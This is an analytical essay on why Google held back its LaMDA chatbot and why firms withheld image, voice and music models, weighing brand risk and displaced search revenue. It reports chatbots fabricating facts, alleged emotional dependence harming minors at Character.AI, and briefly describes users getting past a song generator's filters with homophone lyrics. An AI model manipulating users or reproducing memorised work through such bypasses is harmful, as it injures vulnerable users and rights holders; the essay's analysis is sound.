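The first two entries may describe the same refusal, since a limited release could have meant access for researchers. Nemade worked on the product and gave his name, so his account is the strongest evidence that executives cited safety and fairness. But he had stopped working on the chatbot by the time LaMDA's test results came out. The accounts of the later refusals come from unnamed sources, and readers can't tell how close those sources were to the decisions. De Freitas and Shazeer, who made several of the requests, declined to be interviewed.

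Google's spokesman did not dispute that the company had held the chatbot back. He said it had been through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years", an explanation consistent with almost any motive. He also said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is reliable and safe for daily use. This claim is easier to check, and LaMDA's groundedness score supports it. Current and former employees told the *Journal* that earlier controversies had also made executives wary that public demonstrations could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising.

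One of those controversies began in late 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of language models and complained to colleagues about the demand. Google denied firing her and said the paper was not rigorous enough. A public demonstration of the chatbot would have let outsiders look for the problems she had described, which would have been useful for safety but unpleasant for the company.

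In May 2021 Google demonstrated LaMDA publicly but did not let the public use it. At the company's annual conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Researchers had prepared the conversations only days earlier, after giving Pichai a last-minute demonstration. VentureBeat reported that Pichai called LaMDA "early research", said it sometimes gave nonsensical answers, and said Google was using it internally.

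De Freitas and Shazeer were frustrated and prepared to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and continue their work on LaMDA, according to the *Journal*'s sources, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021. Pichai evidently valued them and their research, so lack of interest is unlikely to be why he refused to commit to a launch.

Lemoine gives another reason for a refusal in his account of May 2022. He had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings or experiences of its own. He said Google dropped its plan for the conference after his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. Google said his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its rules by publishing conversations with the chatbot. Lemoine was in a dispute with Google, which had fired him, and his account makes him the cause of the decision. No other named source confirms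 his account.

If Lemoine was right about the timing, the controversy was more than a public relations problem. Four months earlier, Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people might attribute a personality to such a system, and that someone could exploit this to deceive or manipulate them. Now an engineer who knew LaMDA was a program had become convinced it was sentient. Executives could reasonably have wondered how the public would react, whether they cared more about people's welfare or about press coverage.

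Google did release LaMDA in August 2022, but only in a limited form. According to Gizmodo, people could talk to it only within structured scenarios, which gave them less room to steer it towards offensive or false statements. The app's name also made clear that it was an experiment. Both features addressed safety, quality and brand risk. They also meant that nobody could use LaMDA as a general substitute for Google's search engine.

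Meanwhile, Cheng and Thoppilan reported that Google staff used the pre-trained LaMDA widely in language research, including work on writing computer programs. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Google Search already used technology from the project to recognise when people might need personal help and direct them to suitable organisations. These uses carried less brand risk than a chatbot because users never saw text written by the model.

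### The staff meeting of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About two weeks later, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether this was a "missed opportunity" for Google, according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. 9to5Google (2022) reported that they were especially worried about falling behind because Google had similar technology. These accounts, and those in Gizmodo and The Independent, come from a single report by the broadcaster CNBC.

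Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He and Pichai argued that people might lose trust in Google's other products if its chatbot made mistakes. This concern closely matches the earlier definition of brand risk.

Dean and Pichai's explanation to staff was more candid than the one Google gave in 2020, because Adiwardana and Luong had mentioned only safety and bias, and not that the company was also protecting its reputation. People have little reason to invent a less flattering motive, so the admission is fairly good evidence that reputation mattered. However, they were also defending past decisions to employees who suspected those decisions were wrong. For that audience, saying that Google was more careful because it had more to lose was a better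 answer than saying it had been caught by surprise.

Besides reputation, Dean raised bias, toxicity and safety, and said that some models "make stuff up" when they are unsure. LaMDA had shown the same fault in tests, where roughly a quarter of its factual replies had no support from a known source. Wrong answers were a quality problem that also put Google's reputation at risk.

Dean conceded that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have". He said Google wanted to put its language models into products where people would notice them, instead of keeping them "under the covers", but that it was important to get this right. Within two months the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. Google said it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was imperfect.

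Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. But if the *Journal* reported the company's explanation correctly, the standard for release had depended partly on what others were doing, since excitement about a competitor doesn't make a model safer.

### Too scared, not good enough or underinvested

Google's leaders have since given different explanations of the delay. Co-founder Sergey Brin said at a technology conference in September 2024 that Google had been too timid about deploying its language models. Pichai said at a Salesforce conference in October 2025 that the chatbot still had many problems at the time and was not yet good enough for people to have been comfortable with Google releasing it.

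At Stanford University in December 2025, Brin said that Google had "for sure messed up" by underinvesting and not taking the Transformer seriously enough after publishing the design about eight years earlier. He added that "we were too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025).

Brin and Pichai agree that Google had a working chatbot and held it back because it said foolish or wrong things. They disagree about whether this was a mistake. Google was too scared if the chatbot was fit for some kind of public use, but executives judged the danger correctly if it was not good enough. Underinvestment is a different kind of error, because it concerns what Google built before anyone had a model to release.

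Underinvestment is the explanation that best fits the early years. Google's Meena, presented in 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, described the same year, had 175 billion. By January 2022 Google had closed the gap in scale. Thoppilan and colleagues calculated that training LaMDA took 3.55 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about 13% more than training GPT-3. Model size could not explain Google's hesitation after that.

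Google may have spent too little on turning LaMDA into a product. It used 1,024 of its specialised chips for nearly 58 days to train the model on general text. The fine-tuning that cut unsafe replies by more than half used 64 chips for 36 hours, less than 0.2% of that chip time. Human ratings were the expensive part, but the researchers expected more of them to bring further improvement. If safety was the only reason Google held back an important product, it is a little surprising that the company had not collected far more ratings by 2022.

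The claim that LaMDA was not good enough is harder to assess, because no account of the refusals mentions a score it had to reach. A chatbot that invents facts in a quarter of its factual replies would be a poor encyclopedia, but it might be acceptable for practising a foreign language or writing a story. In Pichai's version, people would not have been comfortable with *Google* releasing it. They might have accepted the same chatbot from an unknown start-up, so his explanation combines quality with brand risk.

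ChatGPT's popularity supports Brin's view that Google was too scared. Millions of people used it even though, as The Independent noted at the time, it often gave confident answers that were wildly wrong. Its popularity shows that people wanted such a product, but doesn't show that it was harmless. It is also much easier to call Google's decision timid after a competitor succeeded by releasing its own chatbot.

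Pichai was running Google when it refused the requests, so he has a reason to describe the decisions as sound. Brin, a co-founder and board member, could criticise them at less risk to himself. But he doesn't think launching early is always right. At the same Stanford event, he said he regretted trying to sell Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, before they were cheap or polished enough.

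These explanations can all be partly true. A company that expects a chatbot to embarrass it has little reason to fund the work needed to make it reliable, and an unreliable chatbot then confirms the fear. The published scores and the December meeting fit this account better than the idea that nervous managers held back a finished product. The weakest explanation is that a safety review alone held back a chatbot everyone else at Google wanted to release. Executives themselves repeatedly declined to go further.

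### What followed at Character.AI

De Freitas and Shazeer incorporated Character Technologies, better known as Character.AI, in November 2021. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In 2022 they opened a service where anyone could create a chatbot with a personality or talk to one someone else had made. Some chatbots played historical figures such as Socrates, and others stock characters such as psychologists. The service attracted millions of users, many of them young.

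In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, De Freitas and Shazeer. In October Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, both founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide, and she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of the service's chatbots. Other families sued over harm to minors.

Google's caution looks wiser in light of these lawsuits. The engineers who had wanted Google to release a chatbot to the public later released one themselves, and parents said it had seriously harmed their children. The LaMDA researchers had already warned that their safety score did not capture slow effects such as a user "developing a dependency relation" with the program, and they listed the manipulation of users' trust as a subject for future research. The reply that recommended comedy to a depressed person is a small example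 of what could go wrong.

But the comparison is only suggestive, because lawsuits contain unproven allegations and a death can have several causes. Character.AI's product also differed from the ones Google had considered. Its users sought out characters for company and role play, sometimes for long periods, whereas Google planned for Assistant to answer questions. Google could have set age limits, restricted romantic conversations or kept to the structured format of AI Test Kitchen. It also had more staff to deal with complaints. However, a chatbot inside Assistant would have reached hundreds of millions of people, so even a much lower rate of harm might have affected more people.

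There is also little sign that Google refused to release the chatbot because users might become dependent on it, although this was a known gap in the tests and a good reason to be careful. Google cited safety, bias and fairness in 2020, and its executives emphasised wrong information and reputation in 2022. There is no record of anyone telling De Freitas and Shazeer that teenagers might become attached to the chatbot.

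The licensing deal shows that Google valued work it had once been unwilling to release, but not whether a release in 2021 would have been safe. Google may have wanted the engineers, the technology or both, and by 2024 it was already offering a chatbot to the public.

Google's refusal may have affected who released such a chatbot more than whether one was released. The two engineers had told colleagues that they were leaving because they were frustrated that they couldn't get their work to the public. If Google had agreed to a limited demonstration, they might have stayed and worked under its review process. They might equally have left later, with a better idea of what users wanted.

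## Why an established firm may hold back what a start-up releases

De Freitas and Shazeer used a start-up to release the kind of chatbot they had worked on at Google, which had kept it inside the company. Economists have two explanations for why an established firm might hold back a product that a start-up would release. The product could damage the firm's brand, or it could conflict with the firm's existing business. Neither explanation requires one firm to be more careful than the other.

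### One name on many products

The brand argument has four premises.

1. Customers can't judge a product's quality until they have used it, so they rely on the name.
2. They treat a failure of one product as evidence about others with the same name.
3. The firm earns far more from those other products than it expects from the new one.
4. The new product fails fairly often, in ways that customers notice.

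If all four are true, a firm's expected loss from releasing a model grows with the size of the business that shares the model's name. A start-up with one product and few customers has little business to lose.

Economists call selling several products under one name, as Canon does with cameras and photocopiers, umbrella branding. There is some evidence from consumer goods that one product's problems can hurt others under the same name. In *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products*, Sullivan (1990) found that reports of sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000 hurt demand for other Audis. Rasmusen (2016) cites a study in which a failed new product reduced purchases by people who already bought the parent brand. But Sullivan also found that Jaguar's first major model change in 17 years increased demand for its other cars. A successful chatbot could have helped Google's other products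 in the same way.

How much a firm risks by selling several products under one name depends on how forgiving its customers are. *Optimal Brand Umbrella Size* (Cabral, 2007) models buyers who stop trusting a brand when its products fail, after which the firm earns nothing more from it. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm sells two products and each works 95% of the time.

- Under separate names, each product has a 5% chance of losing its buyers' trust.
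- Under one name with unforgiving buyers, either failure destroys trust in both products. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.
- Under one name with forgiving buyers, the firm loses their trust only if both products fail at once. The chance is 0.05², or 0.25%.

An established name can reduce or increase the damage a firm suffers from a single failure. Cabral found that a firm that cares a great deal about its future income does best when it sells its products under one name and buyers forgive a failure. Google presumably cares that much, so brand risk would explain its holding back only if its users would not forgive a chatbot's mistakes.

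In Cabral's model, the threat of losing two incomes also gives the firm a stronger reason to make good products. A company worried about its reputation should therefore both delay a chatbot and spend more on making it reliable. Google's small budget for fine-tuning LaMDA does not fit this prediction very well.

Releasing its chatbot under another name would hardly have protected Google's brand from the chatbot's failures, because journalists would have reported on the first day that Google owned it. Cabral rules out damage from one brand to another by assuming that buyers don't know which firm owns which brand.

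### Profit that a new product replaces

The second argument comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compares a monopolist with an inventor in a competitive industry. Each can develop a cheaper way to make the same product.

The monopolist already earns a profit, P, from the old method. The new method would earn it P′ instead, so the invention is worth only P′ − P to it. An inventor in a competitive industry has no such profit to lose. If the invention is good enough to make the old method uncompetitive, the inventor can earn the full P′ by charging other firms to use it. For example, if the old method earns $10 billion and the new one would earn $11 billion, the monopolist gains $1 billion and the inventor gains $11 billion. Arrow concluded that existing monopoly power "acts as a strong disincentive to further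 innovation". Jean Tirole, another economist, later named this the replacement effect.

Arrow's monopolist has less reason to invent, but it would still use a cheaper method once it had one, because its profit with the method (P′) is larger than its profit without it (P). Google had already built LaMDA, so the replacement effect alone can explain why it kept a working chatbot off the market only if the chatbot would have earned less than the income it displaced, or cost too much to launch and run.

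Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market. He considered a firm closer to a competitive one if newcomers could challenge its position with their own inventions.

The argument is also weaker for new products than for cheaper methods. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains that a monopolist can sell the old product to some customers and the new one to others, and sometimes earn more than a newcomer selling only the new one. *Product Innovation Incentives* gives a model in which the monopolist has the greater incentive to innovate if the new product is better than the old one, and the smaller incentive if it is worse. A search company can likewise offer links for some questions and written answers for others.

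Clayton Christensen's book *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) gives a related explanation, describing well-run firms that lose a market because they concentrate on what their current customers want. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, places the book on Arrow's side of the debate, because newcomers are freer to act when they aren't tied to existing customers. But Arrow's monopolist correctly calculates that it has little to gain, while Christensen's firm ends up worse off by making decisions that each seem sensible.

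Launch rules and budgets that favour existing products would support Christensen's version, and some former Google employees describe these. Niki Parmar, who helped design the Transformer, said in an interview quoted by MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, that the company "wanted to optimise for the existing products". Another former employee complained to Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, that Google demanded such a large impact from new ideas that hardly any qualified. Former employees are more likely than others to be dissatisfied with a company, but these complaints are specific and similar.

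### A worked example

The two arguments fit into one sum. A release pays if this is above zero:

new profit − displaced profit − (failure probability × brand loss)

The numbers in this example are invented and cover the same period. An established firm and a start-up have equally good chatbots, each with a 10% chance of an embarrassing failure. Either firm could earn $1.5 billion from its chatbot. The established firm would lose $1.2 billion of its existing profit as customers switched, and a failure would cost it $20 billion in lost sales of everything else. The start-up has no existing profit to lose, and a failure would cost it $0.2 billion.

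Incumbent: 1.5 − 1.2 − (0.1 × 20) = −1.7

Start-up: 1.5 − 0 − (0.1 × 0.2) = +1.48

The incumbent holds back its chatbot, while the start-up releases an equally risky one. Brand loss matters most in this case. Without it, the incumbent would gain 0.3 from a release, even after subtracting the displaced profit. If the release displaced no profit but still damaged the brand, the incumbent would lose 0.5.

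Now suppose the start-up releases first. Customers begin to leave the old product whatever the incumbent does. If it stays out, it loses 2.4 of its existing profit. If it enters, it keeps some of those customers and loses only 1.2. Entering therefore saves 1.2 that it would otherwise have lost:

Incumbent, after the start-up's release: 1.5 + 1.2 − (0.1 × 20) = +0.7

The incumbent now releases its chatbot, although the chatbot is no safer than before. The highest failure probability it could accept was 1.5% before the start-up's release and 13.5% afterwards. A reviewer inside the company might see the release standard loosen ninefold even though nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

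The result depends on the numbers. The start-up would probably take some of the new business too, and if the incumbent's profit from its chatbot fell from 1.5 to below 0.8, entering would no longer pay. On the other hand, the start-up's mistakes might make the public more tolerant. In December 2022, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* argued that ChatGPT would take criticism that might otherwise have fallen on Google, and would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots.

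The sum also leaves out harm to users, except when customers notice it and blame the firm. The start-up's +1.48 therefore means only that the release is profitable for the start-up.

### When an incumbent should move first

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Arrow. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer bid for a patent on a new technology, and whoever spends more gets it. Suppose the monopolist earns $10 billion. If the newcomer wins, the two firms compete, and the monopolist earns $4 billion and the newcomer $3 billion. The monopolist would pay up to $6 billion to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay at most $3 billion to get in. The monopolist can pay more because competition would reduce the industry's total profit. If the new technology is so good that the old one becomes worthless, both firms would bid the same.

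Arrow compared innovation by the monopolist with no innovation, while Gilbert and Newbery compared it with innovation by someone else. The result in the worked example changes from −1.7 to +0.7 for the same reason. An incumbent that is certain a start-up will release soon can count on +0.7 from releasing first. If it is unsure, releasing first is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of the start-up's release is above about 71%, where −1.7 + (2.4 × chance) becomes positive.

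As Gilbert explains, the monopolist's advantage in bidding depends on several conditions. Most of them did not hold for chatbots.

| Condition | Chatbots around 2022 |
|---|---|
| The firm that spends most wins the technology | Success was hard to predict, and even OpenAI was surprised by how quickly people took up ChatGPT |
| One patent keeps everyone else out | Google had published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its models on it |
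| A newcomer that wins can't make a deal with the incumbent | Firms could license technology or buy it, as Google later did with Character.AI |
| The monopolist has no competitor in the old product | Nearly true of Google, which handled about nine in ten general searches in the United States |

Other economists challenged some of these points. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that an incumbent can invest less than a challenger when research may fail. Gilbert adds that this depends on how far the new technology replaces the old one, and that the incumbent may invest more if the two are close substitutes. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if firms can sell patents, the firm that is better at research wins the race. An incumbent could let a start-up take the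 risk and then buy the result.

Even where the conditions hold, a monopolist that wins the patent only has to stop others from selling the new product, and need not sell it itself. The theory explains why a large firm might invest heavily in research on a threat to its own business, but not why it would put the result on sale. Google paid for years of chatbot research without releasing the chatbot. But it also let its researchers publish the Transformer, which a firm trying to keep others out would be unlikely to do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the Transformer's importance was clear to OpenAI the day after the paper appeared.

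Arrow's argument probably describes Google better before ChatGPT than after it. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 from June 2020, so Google could see a competitor coming, but the public did not yet have a chatbot that could replace many Google searches. Once ChatGPT was popular, Google had sales to protect from it. Lemoine, the engineer Google had fired, told TheWrap that if ChatGPT became a real threat, the company would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA".

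### Google's advertisers and publishers

Google Search earned more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Advertising as a whole brought in about 80%. In 2024, according to MacKenzie, advertising still supplied three quarters of Alphabet's revenue, including nearly $200 billion from advertisements next to search results.

A chatbot threatened this income because a written answer leaves less room for advertisements. Subscriptions did not look like a good replacement. In a May 2023 survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, 93% of people said they would not want to pay more than $10 a month for a chatbot. The company was still unsure what to do that summer, when its search chief, Elizabeth Reid, told Kahn that "we are continuing to experiment with ads".

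Google also had reason to worry about publishers, whose websites supply the information its search engine finds. If readers get a full answer from Google, fewer visit the site it came from. Executives said internally that AI answers must link to their sources and not upset website owners, according to an unnamed person cited by Fox Business. Prabhakar Raghavan, who oversaw search, said publicly in February 2023 that Google had been careful about "ecosystem concerns". Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, said later that year that users of Bing's chatbot were more likely to click on links than users of ordinary Bing. But Microsoft had a tiny share of the search market and good reason to reassure publishers.

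These statements show that Google considered publishers when it was preparing AI answers for release. The statements came after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show that publishers influenced the refusals of 2020 and 2021.

The antitrust case *United States v. Google* provides better evidence that Google had little competition, as Arrow's argument assumes. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google was a monopolist in general search and in the text advertisements that accompany it. The court found that Google handled 89.2% of general searches in the United States, and 94.9% of those on mobile devices. The ruling rested largely on contracts that made Google the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. The court estimated that Google paid Apple about $20 billion under their contract in 2022, so Google was evidently willing to pay a great deal to protect its search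 income. A chatbot that people open directly could bypass those defaults. But the findings concern how Google distributed its search engine, and they don't establish why it kept LaMDA inside the company.

The accounts from inside Google support the brand argument more strongly, because its leaders openly cited reputation in December 2022. Employees also described a fear for search advertising, which could have been a fear that a chatbot would replace searches or that an embarrassing one would make people trust Google's searches less. Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Assistant before he led product development for Bard, gave Kahn the simpler explanation that unreliable answers had kept LaMDA out of Assistant.

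The clearest statements about lost clicks came from outsiders. TheWrap reported that Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, had cited Christensen's book and argued that Google doesn't want people to simply get the answer to every problem. Levie's reasoning is plausible, but he wasn't present when Google made the decisions. Google's executives had little to gain from saying that they were protecting advertising income.

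### Search revenue after AI answers arrived

Google began testing written answers in its search engine in 2023. It later added summaries called AI Overviews and a chatbot-like search page called AI Mode, which had more than 75 million daily users by October 2025. That month, the company said in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that AI Mode was already increasing the total number of searches.

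Google's search revenue kept growing in 2026. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported a 17% year-on-year increase for the second quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $63.35 billion, up 12%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Four quarters at that level would total about $250 billion, more than one and a half times what Google Search earned in 2022.

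But the third quarter also gave the best evidence so far that AI answers displace advertising income. Searches grew at their fastest rate in five years, while revenue growth slowed for the second quarter in a row. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that Google gave lower income from AI Mode as one of the reasons. Forrester (2026) concluded in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* that use of AI Mode was growing faster than its income, and that all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown were temporary.

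*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on advertisements rose by 8% and the price of each click by 4%. Together these account for the 12% growth in revenue. Google also showed 14% fewer advertisements on its partners' websites. This fall could be due to fewer visits to publishers or a change in which sites Google works with.

The third-quarter results support the premise that the replacement argument depends on, which is that a search in AI Mode brings in less money than an ordinary one, at least for now. A company with no competitors would therefore have a reason to delay AI Mode, but Google made it available in 40 languages. The worked example predicts this once a competitor has released its own product, because people who want a written answer can get one elsewhere.

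The growth in total revenue is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because nobody can observe what Google would have earned without any chatbots, its own or its competitors'. Results from 2026 also don't show what executives expected in 2020, though they do show that a fear of losing advertising income would have been reasonable.

### The fall after Bard's error

Google announced Bard in February 2023 with a screenshot in which Bard wrongly stated that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. A telescope on Earth had done so in 2004. Alphabet lost $100 billion of its market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported the error, according to Kahn.

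This looks like a direct measure of brand loss. One wrong answer about astronomy injured nobody, yet it apparently cost the company about 8% of the $1.2 trillion it was worth in December. Even if only a fifth of the fall reflected damage to Google's name, that damage would be $20 billion, the same as the invented figure in the worked example.

However, Google's share price also reflected what investors were learning about a competitor. Microsoft presented its new Bing, which used OpenAI's technology, that same week. Investors may have taken the error as a sign that Google was behind and worried that searches would move to Microsoft or OpenAI. That loss would be closer to Arrow's displaced profit than to brand loss.

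Investors seem to have cared more about whether Google could compete than about whether its chatbot was always right. Alphabet's shares had already fallen by 12% in the five weeks after ChatGPT's release, before Google had a public chatbot that could embarrass it. The shares recovered in the spring as Google announced more AI products, even though Bard still made things up, and analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley praised Google's faster pace. Bard's mistake also does not seem to have damaged trust in Google's other products, since its share of the search market had risen slightly, to 93.1%, by that July.

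Market share is a crude measure of trust, though, because people can trust a search engine less and still use it out of habit, especially if it is the default on their phone. Some of the $100 billion could therefore have been damage to the brand that did not show up in users' behaviour.

Google should have tested Bard for longer if the fall reflected damage to the brand. But if the cause was fear of competition, Google had already waited too long, and another delay might have cost even more.

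Alphabet's shares fell much further, by about 12.6%, on October 29, 2026, the day after it reported its third-quarter results (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) put the loss at $482 billion. Much of the coverage blamed the lower income from AI Mode, and there was no embarrassing answer this time. But profit also disappointed investors, who had expected about $3.01 per share when Alphabet earned $2.12, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Xinhua attributed most of the decline in profit to losses on Alphabet's investments in other companies, which are unrelated to how people search.

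## Image, voice and music models described but not released, 2022 to 2024

Companies usually gave their reasons for holding back image, voice and music models in the paper or web page that introduced the model. Readers can therefore compare those reasons with the tests behind them and with what the company released later. Google's reasons for holding back LaMDA, by contrast, came out mostly through former staff and press reports.

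### Three Google models and one dataset

In May 2022 Google introduced Imagen, which turns a written description into a picture, but released neither its code nor a public demo. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) attributes this decision to the risk that people could use such a model for harassment and misinformation, and to harmful material in its training data. The paper also reports that people preferred Imagen's pictures to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, so poor overall quality is an unlikely reason for holding it back.

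Almost half of Imagen's 860 million captioned images came from LAION-400M, a public collection taken from the web. Outside researchers had audited the collection and found pornography, racist slurs and stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues' own checks suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to depict professions according to Western gender stereotypes. They called these checks small and preliminary, and gave no figures.

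The Imagen paper does give figures for realism. Raters who were asked which of two pictures looked more real chose Imagen's over an actual photograph 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The figure rose to 43.9% when the descriptions involved no people. Imagen's best-documented weakness was therefore the poor quality of its pictures of people, and there was much less evidence of bias.

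A month later another Google team described Parti, an image model with 20 billion parameters, in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). The team had heavily filtered most of the training data but later added the LAION-400M dataset, which improved the model's performance but also led it to produce explicit images in some contexts. The researchers cited bias and deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) among their reasons for not releasing the model, code or data. They said Parti was not meant for pictures of people, and many of their examples used animals such as raccoons and wombats instead. Their evidence of bias, again informal, was that requests for wedding clothes seemed to produce mostly Western women's clothes.

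In October 2022, Google introduced Imagen Video, which made clips of about five seconds, and gave a clearer condition for releasing it. In internal tests, filters on requests and finished videos removed much of the explicit and violent material, but stereotypes were harder to detect. Google Research's *Imagen Video* states that the company would not release the model or its source code "until these concerns are mitigated". The training data again included LAION-400M, according to Stuff's *Google withholds public access to Imagen Video AI amid misuse fears* (2022).

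The audit of LAION-400M had appeared in October 2021, a year before Imagen Video, so Google trained a model on data with known problems and then cited problematic data as a reason to withhold it. A team preparing a product would probably have chosen cleaner data, even if the videos came out slightly worse. Saharia and colleagues had said that user applications were largely outside the scope of their work. Google's stated reason may well have been true, but these models also look like research projects that nobody had planned to release.

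### Galactica's three days online

By contrast, Meta put a language model called Galactica online the following month, on 15 November 2022, to help scientists find and summarise research. *Galactica* (2022) emphasises that the model was trained on a curated collection of scientific knowledge instead of an unfiltered copy of the web. The model scored 68.2% on a test of equations, well above GPT-3's 49.0% but still poor for a scientific reference work.

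Anyone could ask the demo for an encyclopaedia-style article, and users soon found that it wrote false ones as fluently as true ones. It produced a history of bears in space and an account of the benefits of eating crushed glass. It also invented papers and attributed them to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried it on subjects he knew and found the answers wrong or biased but authoritative in tone. He worried that such text would slip into scientific papers, where it would be hard to detect. Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

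Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica. He compared it to driver assistance, saying it would make writing a paper easier but leave the scientist in charge. When the demo closed, he complained sarcastically that people could no longer have fun by misusing it. Meta had warned users that the model could make things up.

LeCun's defence is fairly strong for an expert who checks every line, but weaker for someone who reads the finished text without having seen the warning, which was Black's concern. The critics were looking for failures, so their examples don't show how often Galactica was wrong in ordinary use.

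Meta withdrew the version of the model it could monitor and switch off, but left the weights, which it could not recall, available to researchers. This seems more like a response to embarrassment than an attempt to prevent fake science, although few casual users had the skill and hardware to run the weights themselves. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts, and kept it online. LeCun said in January 2023 that Google and Meta both had a lot to lose from systems that make things up.

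### MusicLM's test for copied music

In January 2023 Google described MusicLM, which composes music from a written description. Its main concern this time was that the model might copy other people's work, and the researchers measured how often it did. MusicLM had learned from 280,000 hours of music, and a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them. Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *MusicLM*, tested this in four steps:

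1. They picked recordings at random from the training data.
2. They gave the model a coded summary of each recording, along with anything from none to ten seconds of its opening.
3. The model continued the music for five seconds.
4. They compared the result with what came next in the original.

Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched the original exactly. Two passages can differ in the model's internal code and still sound alike, so the researchers also compared the overall mix of sounds and found an approximate match for about 1%. The closest of these were monotonous passages. If the sample was typical of the five million training clips, the model could have continued fewer than 10,000 of them exactly and about 50,000 approximately.

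These figures may overstate the risk to musicians, because an ordinary user would type a description and could not supply the coded summary or the opening of a recording. The test also covered only the first of the model's two main stages, and the second adds variation. But some approximate matches appeared even when the model received none of the original audio.

Agostinelli and colleagues wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". They didn't say what rate of copying would be acceptable. Even a very low rate could lead to a lawsuit, so copyright law may have mattered as much as the company's own standards.

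Less than four months later, in May 2023, Google let the public sign up to try MusicLM in its AI Test Kitchen app. The app blocked requests that named particular artists. That makes it harder to imitate a musician on purpose, but it doesn't remove memorised recordings from the model. Google was still keeping the model itself private in August, when *A Survey of AI Music Generation Tools and Models* (2023) described this as unfortunate.

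Developers can also use a memorisation test to support a release. For *Stable Audio Open* (2024), a sound generator with downloadable weights, the researchers listened to the outputs closest to the training data and found no copied music, only similar versions of simple sounds such as a storm. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that most developers of these systems still don't measure memorisation. It also describes an attack in which users get past a song generator's filters by replacing lyrics with words that sound the same, causing the model to reproduce songs it has memorised.

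### Copying a voice or a face

Microsoft's VALL-E, also from January 2023, could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Six listeners rated its speech 4.38 out of 5 on average for similarity to the real speaker, against 4.5 for genuine recordings of the same person. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) warned that someone could use the model to impersonate a specific speaker or fool a system that identifies people by voice, and suggested building a detector. The project's web page, *VALL-E Family*, added that real-world use should include a way to make sure speakers approve the use of their voices.

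Barton (2023) asked on Microsoft's support forum which subscription was needed to use VALL-E (*How do we gain access to VALL-E?*). A moderator replied that VALL-E was a research project with no public access or waiting list, and referred Barton to Custom Neural Voice, which Microsoft had released in 2021 with a consent check.

Quality may at first have been part of the reason Microsoft held back VALL-E, which sometimes skipped or repeated words. Its successor largely solved this problem. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported that the new model matched human recordings on two standard sets of test sentences. But Microsoft was more explicit about withholding this model, saying it had no plans to put VALL-E 2 into a product or expand public access. This suggests that poor quality was not the main obstacle to release.

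In June, *Voicebox* (2023) presented Meta's speech generator. The Stack reported that the company was withholding the model and code until synthetic speech was easier to detect, and was working on a hidden watermark that would identify the audio without making it sound worse. In December, *Audiobox* (2023) described a successor, and Meta opened a web demo that put such a watermark in its audio.

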